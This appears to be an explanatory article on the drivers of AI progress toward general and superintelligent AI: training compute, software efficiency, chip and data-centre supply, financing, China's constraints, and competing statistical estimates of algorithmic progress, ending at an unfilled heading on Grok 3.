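# Compute, Architecture and Reasoning as Drivers of Progress Toward General and Superintelligent AI

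## How computing power, efficiency and reasoning are counted toward general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people or organisations at them. Forecasts of when either will arrive often rest on three trends in how companies build AI models. Developers train models with more computing power every year and get more out of each unit of it. They improve the models' architecture, which is the set of operations a neural network applies to its input and the order of those operations. Since 2024 they have also sold models trained to reason at length, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers have quantified these trends, and a common type of forecast multiplies the figures together and extrapolates the result.

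Researchers agree less on what counts as AGI or superintelligence than on the trends toward them. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Current models already outperform people at many tasks, so the first AGI by this definition would be superhuman at much of what it did. They use "superintelligence" (ASI) for a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had worked on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. Other researchers divide AGI into as many as five levels. A forecast date for AGI is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster specifies the threshold.

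### Training, loss and FLOP

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, often hundreds of billions of them. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. The loss measures the error of these predictions as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, about 2.08. Some researchers quote perplexity, the exponential of the loss. In this example it is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models (models fresh from pre-training) over time and suggested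 using it to track progress, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026).

Post-training refers to the later stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour and skills. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Reasoning models are produced at this stage. According to Genewein and colleagues, the stages after general pre-training have started to match and overtake it in compute use over the last year. Inference means running the finished model. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which testers score a model.

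Researchers count all this computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a training run, a simple rule gives the approximate total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process one token, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, so the usual rule is that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, only the parameters in use count. The rule works less well for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate its attempts before it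 can learn from them, and it leaves out the failed runs and small experiments before a big run.

Inference requires only a forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP to produce an answer of 200 tokens. If it first generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or roughly 50 times as much.

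Loss falls with scale in a regular way. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs to describe the fall, and a common form is

L = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, since text is never fully predictable, and the other constants are fitted. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow, so enlarging only one of them soon does little to reduce the loss. If both grow in the best proportion, the law reduces to L = E + k / C^γ, where C is training compute. If γ is 0.15, for example, ten times more compute removes about 29% of the loss above E, and the next tenfold increase removes 29% of what is left. Each step takes ten times the compute of the one before, which is why people in this field count in factors and powers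 of ten. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but also cite cases where the simple versions fail.

### Effective compute

Better methods let a developer reach the same loss or benchmark score with less training compute. A researcher at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, calls this "software progress" in the group's newsletter and uses the term to cover both better algorithms and better data. Many papers call all of it "algorithmic progress", which the researcher considers a misnomer because most of the gain may come from data. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the total efficiency gain since a reference date. For example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP using methods three times as efficient as those at the reference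 date counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Suppose that each year hardware delivers 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, developers spend twice as much, and software progress makes each FLOP three times as effective. Physical compute then grows threefold a year (1.5 × 2), and effective compute grows ninefold (1.5 × 2 × 3). Over three years, effective compute grows by a factor of 9³, or 729.

A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every (12 × ln 2) / ln g months. A factor of 3 gives 8.32 / 1.10, or about 7.6 months.

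| Growth per year | Doubling time | Powers of ten per year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1.5 | 20.5 months | 0.18 | ×3.4 |
| ×2 | 12 months | 0.30 | ×8 |
| ×3 | 7.6 months | 0.48 | ×27 |
| ×9 | 3.8 months | 0.95 | ×729 |
| ×10 | 3.6 months | 1 | ×1,000 |

Errors in the estimates also multiply. The Epoch AI researcher's best guess for software progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Replacing the software factor of 3 with 2 or 50 gives total growth over three years of 216-fold or about 3.4 million-fold.

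Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent, and they may not be. Some methods improve efficiency only slightly in small training runs but greatly in large ones. Part of what looks like software progress would then result from higher spending on compute, and would fade if that spending levelled off.

Architecture is not a separate factor in the calculation because a better architecture counts as software progress. Training a model to reason also counts as software progress to the extent that it lets the model reach a given score with less training compute. But the model reaches that score by using more compute for each answer, and effective training compute doesn't include this additional compute. The same researcher notes that existing estimates of software progress also capture post-training poorly, because companies publish so little about how much compute they use for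 it.

### Two kinds of compounding

Writers on AI progress use "compound" in two senses. Sometimes they mean that factors multiply each other, as hardware, spending and software do in the calculation above. If each factor grows at a constant rate, so does the product, and its doubling time stays the same. At other times they mean that one gain speeds up later gains. If better AI speeds up AI research, for example, next year's improvement will be larger than this year's.

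Accelerating progress quickly outpaces steady progress. Suppose that software improves threefold in the first year and that AI then speeds up research by 50% each year. The second year brings 1.5 years of progress at the original pace, a factor of 3^1.5, or about 5.2. The third brings 2.25 years' worth, a factor of about 11.8. Over the three years, software improves by a factor of about 185, compared with 27 at a steady pace.

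On a chart with a logarithmic axis, steady growth is a straight line and feedback bends the line upward. But the shape doesn't reliably show whether there is feedback, because a sudden increase in company spending can also bend the line, and the line can stay straight despite feedback if new ideas become harder to find as fast as AI speeds up the search for them. Genewein and colleagues describe competing accelerating and decelerating forces, and they think the difference between the two rates is hard to measure early on. In the extreme case of hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity itself and the equation reaches infinity in finite time. Real systems run into friction long before that, and the curve flattens into an S. Nobody knows where the friction would begin for automated AI research, and growth models differ on whether the feedback could sustain itself.

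### Aschenbrenner's count and Genewein's essay

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the multiplying argument in 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He began with Epoch AI's estimates of past training runs, which were about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 in 2019, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 (the figure that the rule of six gives) and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023. He used longer records to estimate that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, a year. His third category, "unhobbling", covers changes such as tools, human feedback and writing out a chain of thought, which release a model's latent abilities. He left these changes out of his effective-compute total and expected them to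 turn chatbots into agents that could work as remote colleagues.

Aschenbrenner concluded that effective compute would grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4. His yearly growth rates give only 10,000-fold. The extra factor of ten requires the larger of his two hardware scenarios, in which training compute rises a thousandfold by the end of 2027 on clusters that cost more than $100 billion. He called that scenario plausible and a hundredfold rise very likely.

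He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, though he admitted that the comparison with children was highly imperfect. He reasoned that another increase by the same factor should bring another jump of the same size, producing models by 2027 that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He also warned that without new methods, developers could run short of data and progress would plateau despite the investment. Llama 3, Meta's model of that year, had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large public crawl of the web held about 30 trillion after deduplication.

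Tim Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and lead author of *From AGI to ASI*, applied the same kind of calculation to progress beyond AGI in an essay of 19 November 2026, *What comes after AGI?* The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *成本狂降至 100 万分之一* that he estimates effective compute has grown at least tenfold a year over the past decade, with factors of 1.5 from hardware performance per dollar, 3 from algorithms and 2.5 from spending. These multiply to 11.25, which *From AGI to ASI* rounds down to 10. *Что будет после AGI*, an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives the algorithmic factor as 3 to 6, which would raise the product to as much as 22.5.

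Ten more years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, the world could in principle run more copies than there are people. Both news sites put a different figure in their headlines, that a task needing $1 billion of computing today might need $1,000 in a decade. That calculation leaves out growth in spending and counts only gains in hardware and algorithms, which give 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year. Genewein and colleagues lower this to 4, and 4¹⁰ is about a million. The calculation applies to work that AI can already do at great expense, such as porting a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. They concede that more advanced systems may need much more compute, which would reduce the saving.

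Genewein and colleagues name four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The first is to continue scaling models and data. The second is a shift to a new technological paradigm, and the third is better coordination among many AI agents, so that together they achieve what no single agent could. The fourth is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, and it is the only route that consists of compounding feedback. The routes can run in parallel and reinforce one another, but Genewein and colleagues point out that only scaling has a historical record to which anyone can fit a forecasting model.

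### From effective compute to ability

Effective compute measures an input, expressed as the size of the training run that older methods would have needed. Relating it to general ability requires separate evidence. Genewein and colleagues leave open where that relation falls between two extremes. If each equal gain in capability takes ten times more effective compute, then tenfold growth a year produces one such gain a year, and progress is linear. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. Over three years, the same thousandfold increase in effective compute would produce three equal gains in the first case and a thousandfold rise in capability in the second.

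Either simple relation may fail in some cases. More computing power alone does little for brute-force search, even in chess, where programs became strong by searching better. Developers can also spend effective compute on running more copies of a model, which makes no single copy more intelligent, though a million well-organised copies might be far more capable collectively. They can also tune a model to do well on benchmarks without making it equally good at real work. The Epoch AI researcher suspects that such tuning inflates measured software progress somewhat, but not by much, since models generalise to some extent.

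A model can be more capable than its predecessor despite using less training compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, its predecessor, because the company was short of time and focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on most benchmarks.

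## Records of computing power: how fast it has grown and what limits it

Training compute is easier to track than software progress because chips, buildings and power connections appear in company accounts, customs records and satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard dated 5 November, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Spending, chip supply and chip quality have grown more slowly.

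| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | ×5 | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
| Cost of a leading training run | ×3.5 | 6.6 months | recent years |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | ×3.3 | 7 months | since August 2024 |
| Capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | ×2.5 | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | ×1.49 | 1.7 years | since 2023 |
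| Chip performance per watt | ×1.3 to 1.4 | 2.1 to 2.7 years | recent generations |

The cost of a run has grown by a factor of 3.5 and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Their product, 5.2, agrees with the growth in training compute. This is faster than the threefold growth that Aschenbrenner assumed and the 3.75-fold growth that Genewein's factors for hardware and spending imply.

The fivefold annual growth in training compute describes the largest models, which have not always been the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant more than fifty times. Since early 2025, estimates of the compute used to train closed models have also been based on little data.

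Worldwide spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, would invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

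### Estimating what companies do not publish

Few developers disclose the FLOP of a training run. If outsiders know a model's parameters and training tokens, they can apply the rule of six. If they know the hardware instead, they can use

training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It is often between 30% and 45%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. When developers disclose too little about a model for either method, Epoch AI checks whether its benchmark scores match or beat those of models known to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

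A company's total computing capacity needs a similar calculation. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents (H100e). Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines one H100e as the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) combines that figure with the power draw of Nvidia's servers and an assumed mix of older and newer chips to estimate that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, or about 1,090 watts for each. The 90% interval is 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The assumed mix affects the estimate because newer chips do more computation per watt.

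These estimates of OpenAI's capacity are roughly consistent with the $16 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. If its capacity grew at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e over the year, it averaged about 900,000 H100e. OpenAI would then have paid about $2 per H100e per hour, close to what cloud companies charged for an H100 at the time.

The interval is narrow enough to show that OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in a year, but not to rank the leading companies. Google DeepMind's median estimate is 1.58 million H100e, with an interval of 1.01 million to 2.55 million, so either company could have had more capacity.

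### Where a chip's gains come from

Chipmakers shrink transistors to fit more of them on a piece of silicon. They can't add more by enlarging the silicon, since the processors in leading AI chips are already about as big as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Designers also rearrange the circuits to suit the matrix multiplications that make up neural networks. Both kinds of improvement can continue, though each new manufacturing process is harder than the last.

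Lower-precision arithmetic has been a separate source of speed. A chip handles roughly twice as many 16-bit numbers per second as 32-bit ones. AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and the three halvings from 32 to 4 make the arithmetic about eight times faster. This gain is a one-off because a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, and according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), there is little or no room to shrink the formats further.

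Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. It matters most when a model generates long answers, because the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each new token. Links between chips move data across a whole cluster. Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them together, with 384 in its CloudMatrix system. According to SemiAnalysis, CloudMatrix has five times as many chips as Nvidia's comparable system, and each chip is a third as fast as Nvidia's, so the whole system is almost twice as fast.

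Better memory and links raise a chip's utilisation by reducing the time it spends waiting, but they don't change its rated speed. In training, this gain is limited because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. Inference can still gain a lot. Jason Li reports in Epoch AI's *AI chips* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Figures in H100e therefore understate how much more work the newest chips do for users.

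The growth of 49% a year in performance per dollar may overstate the long-run trend, because the record begins in 2023. Performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Since the early 2010s it has doubled about every 2.5 years, which is 32% a year. Epoch AI says that energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, but also that it doubles every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Its comparison of two Nvidia chips is closer to the lower figure. The B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year.

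### Training, experiments and users

Only part of a company's compute goes into its next model. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving users. The research share was higher in 2024, and most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic's 2025 expenses were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. A company can therefore train a much larger model without buying any chips if it runs fewer experiments or serves fewer users, though the number of experiments it can run may be what limits its research.

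The leading AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs recommender systems for advertising and social media, smaller developers' models, and image, biology and robotics models.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6

Each of OpenAI's earlier whole-numbered GPT models used about a hundred times the training compute of its predecessor, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reasoning training. Until late 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. They then found ways to scale up post-training effectively, which let them match a model's performance with about a tenth of its pre-training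 compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once required $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But post-training a bigger model takes more time, more compute for testing and more specially prepared data, and OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. The saving applied only to the final training run, but OpenAI's projected spending on all research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

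Epoch AI expected the exception to be brief. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in eight months. After that, any further increase would cost as much as enlarging the whole run. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described its training run as the company's largest ever, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) identifies the hardware as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and adds that 400,000 chips are due to come online next.

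The chip count gives only a rough estimate of the run's total FLOP. Each chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 of them running for three months at 35% utilisation would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the run lasted anywhere from two to six months, at 25% to 45% utilisation and possibly in 8-bit arithmetic, the total could be as low as 3 × 10²⁶ or as high as 3.5 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. Fivefold annual growth from that level would give about 3.3 × 10²⁷ after fourteen months, which is near the top of the range. GPT-6 may well be OpenAI's largest model, but its compute could still be below the trend.

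### Limits for the rest of the decade

*How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie) cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of past growth in training compute to more chips, 33% to longer training runs and 27% to better chips. Since 2020, the length of leading runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. It expects leading runs to reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold (5 / 1.4), unless developers added chips faster.

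Electricity supply has not stopped the largest projects so far. AI data centres worldwide draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. The power needed per dollar of chips has stayed about flat, so electricity use rises with spending. University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) describes American developers waiting eight years for a grid connection, but Epoch AI finds that companies build gigawatt-scale sites in about two years, so the leading projects evidently get power sooner.

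Construction times also make near-term growth partly predictable. The largest data centre today, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.5 million H100e. Epoch AI records that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate that would bring it to about 6 million H100e by January 2028. But Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach only 3.7 million by then, so growth in single sites is about to slow unless a bigger project appears. Developers could respond by training across several sites, which is less efficient.

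Chip production depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of their high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Supply is still growing fast, but annual growth in new capacity has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

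OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than this supply by taking a larger share of it. Together they had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry. To sustain fourfold growth at that point, the world would have to more than double its AI investment every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that means over $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI concludes in its newsletter that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's own dashboard, which shows present trends as apparently set to continue through 2030. The newsletter's case is better supported because it includes the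 arithmetic. Epoch doesn't predict a sudden stop there, because even flat investment would add to the stock of chips for years, but slower growth in compute could also slow the growth in capabilities.

Finance looks less restrictive in the short run. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the programme when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Lenders lent against Anthropic's future lease payments. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on the chips if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest block of debt with that promise pays 5.75% interest. A smaller block without it pays 8.5%, partly because its holders are also last in line for repayment.

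Revenue growth helps. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. But Broadcom and Google, which backs the data centre leases, both profit from the same boom, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt the borrower and its guarantors together. The hyperscalers also have a smaller financial cushion than before. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that their investment was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

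### China's data centres

China has plenty of generating capacity but too few advanced chips, the opposite of the shortage usually described in the United States. Its capacity is about 3,400 gigawatts, roughly two and a half times the American total. US export controls restrict its purchases of chips and of the machines and memory needed to make them. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China.

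Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia illustrates the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100e, rising to 104,000 when another building opens, probably in late December. In November, Epoch AI put the larger figure at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The estimate draws on company disclosures, the local rate of rack occupancy and satellite images, which analysts checked for finished cooling towers, parked cars and colour streaks from moving fans to judge which buildings were running.

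Horinger also provides less computing power per megawatt and per dollar than the Texas site where OpenAI trained GPT-6. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt and cost about $79,000 per H100e. The Texas site has about 1,240 per megawatt at about $31,000 each, based on the figures in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). Huawei therefore needs about 2.6 times as much electricity and money for the same rated computing power, though abundant power makes the extra electricity easier to supply.

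Memory is the main obstacle to Huawei closing the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory will narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computation per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplied together, these give Nvidia a lead in total computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028.

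Chinese developers have other sources of chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in a median of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, 2026). At the speed Epoch AI assumes for that chip, they would add about 80,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has today. DeepSeek intends to use them to serve its users and has no current plans to train models on them.

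## Statistical estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient

Researchers infer software progress from finished models, using each model's release date, estimated training compute and measured ability. They then calculate how much less compute newer models need to match older ones. Central estimates for language models range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. Researchers disagree partly because compute and software have grown together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. They also measure different things, and matching a known capability with less compute is easier than reaching a new one.

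### Fixed scores and fitted curves

The more direct method tracks how the training compute needed to reach a fixed score falls over time. A researcher picks a score on some test, lists the models that reach it in order of release, and keeps only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. On a chart with a logarithmic axis for compute, the slope of a straight line through these models gives the yearly reduction in compute. If the least compute used by a model that reached the score was 10²⁴ FLOP in one year and 10²³ FLOP a year later, software progress was tenfold.

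Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied this idea to image recognition in 2020 (recounted in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, 2024). They rebuilt popular open-source image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

Researchers can also compare models that used the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI estimated that this difference represents an efficiency gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, based on how MMLU scores rise with pre-training compute among OpenAI's GPT models without reasoning training. Over five years, those rates multiply to 32-fold and about 3,000-fold. GPT-3 took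 about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a model built with its methods would have needed between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP to match gpt-oss-20b. The lower figure is about the size of GPT-4's training run, and the upper is within the range estimated for GPT-6. The comparison somewhat favors gpt-oss-20b, because it reasons before it answers and so uses more compute for each question.

Regression uses all the available models at once. Ho and colleagues began with the standard scaling law and assumed that better methods make every parameter and every training token count for more as time passes:

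L = E + a / (N e^(gt))^α + b / (D e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the growth rates of parameter and data efficiency. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h and doubles every ln 2 / (g + h) years.

The regression estimates two quantities. The first is β, which measures how fast the data term shrinks when developers add data. The second is β × h, which measures how fast the term shrinks each year when the amount of data stays the same. Dividing the second by the first gives h. Suppose the second is 0.05. If β is also 0.05, h is 1 and effective data grow by a factor of e, or 2.7, each year. If β is 0.10, h is 0.5 and the factor falls to 1.6. A modest error in β, the estimated benefit of scale, therefore greatly changes the estimated rate of software progress.

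Anson Ho, the lead author, compares the two methods in a blog post, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). With regression, the researcher doesn't have to choose a score, because the method in effect averages over many of them. But it needs a lot of data and assumes a particular scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

In the 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues analyzed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose training compute spanned more than eight orders of magnitude. They measured ability by perplexity on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose among them by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which means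 training efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year (1.8 to 5.3). Larger training runs contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did.

The threefold figure became the standard one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists it with two similar estimates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, with access to his company's private results, and researchers who studied falling prices estimated threefold. When Epoch AI recalculated the uncertainty of the 2024 estimate with updated data, the interval widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. The estimate also covers only pre-training, so it omits the methods that produced reasoning models.

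### Newer estimates

Perplexity on old text is a poor guide to whether a model can write software or solve a physics problem. Benchmarks test such skills more directly, but models often reach the top score within a year or two, which leaves too short a record for a trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many short records into a long one. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and fitted all of them together with the formula

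score = σ(slope × (C − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and it estimated a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, in different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

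To extract software progress, Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × ln(compute) + b

The constant k measures the benefit of scale, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with one recipe, so that differences in method could not distort it. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough public data, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6-fold.

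The estimates differ widely across the three model families. Progress is 4-fold a year based on Llama 2 and 20-fold based on Llama 3.1, and the intervals for the three families together run from 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues don't know why compute appears to help Llama 3.1 so much less, and they trust that family's result less than the others.

They also tried other methods on the same collection of scores. Estimating k from every model with a known compute figure gave 2.7-fold or 3.5-fold progress, depending on which models they counted as the frontier. They expected these figures to be too low, because later models tend to have both more compute and better software, and this method attributes the gains from both to compute. A regression on both compute and release date gave 20-fold. The fixed-score method, applied to ten overlapping bands of capability, gave a median of 10-fold and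 a range from 2-fold to 400-fold.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, used only the fixed-score method. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The index was then an average of ten benchmarks. Scher set a threshold at every fifth point on the index and, for each threshold, drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute required fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward thresholds with better data came to 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. Estimates from individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and no line had more than eight models.

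Scher checked the result against two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. That is equivalent to a 40-fold gain in training efficiency per year. But the newer model reasoned at such length that it cost more to run, so its developers had replaced some training compute with inference compute.

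| Study | Data | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | image classifiers, 2012–2019 | fixed score | ×1.7 | none |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | regression on loss | ×2.8 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | joint scale of 38 benchmarks | k from Llama families | ×6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | same scale | regression on compute and date | ×20 | 7 to 40 |
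| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | same scale | fixed score | ×10 (median) | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025 (MIRI) | Intelligence Index, 2023–2025 | fixed score | ×16 (median), ×57 (weighted) | 2 to 30,000 |

In another 2025 statistical study, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated 3-fold progress, with an interval of 2 to 40, according to Epoch AI.

### The dispute over Grok 3

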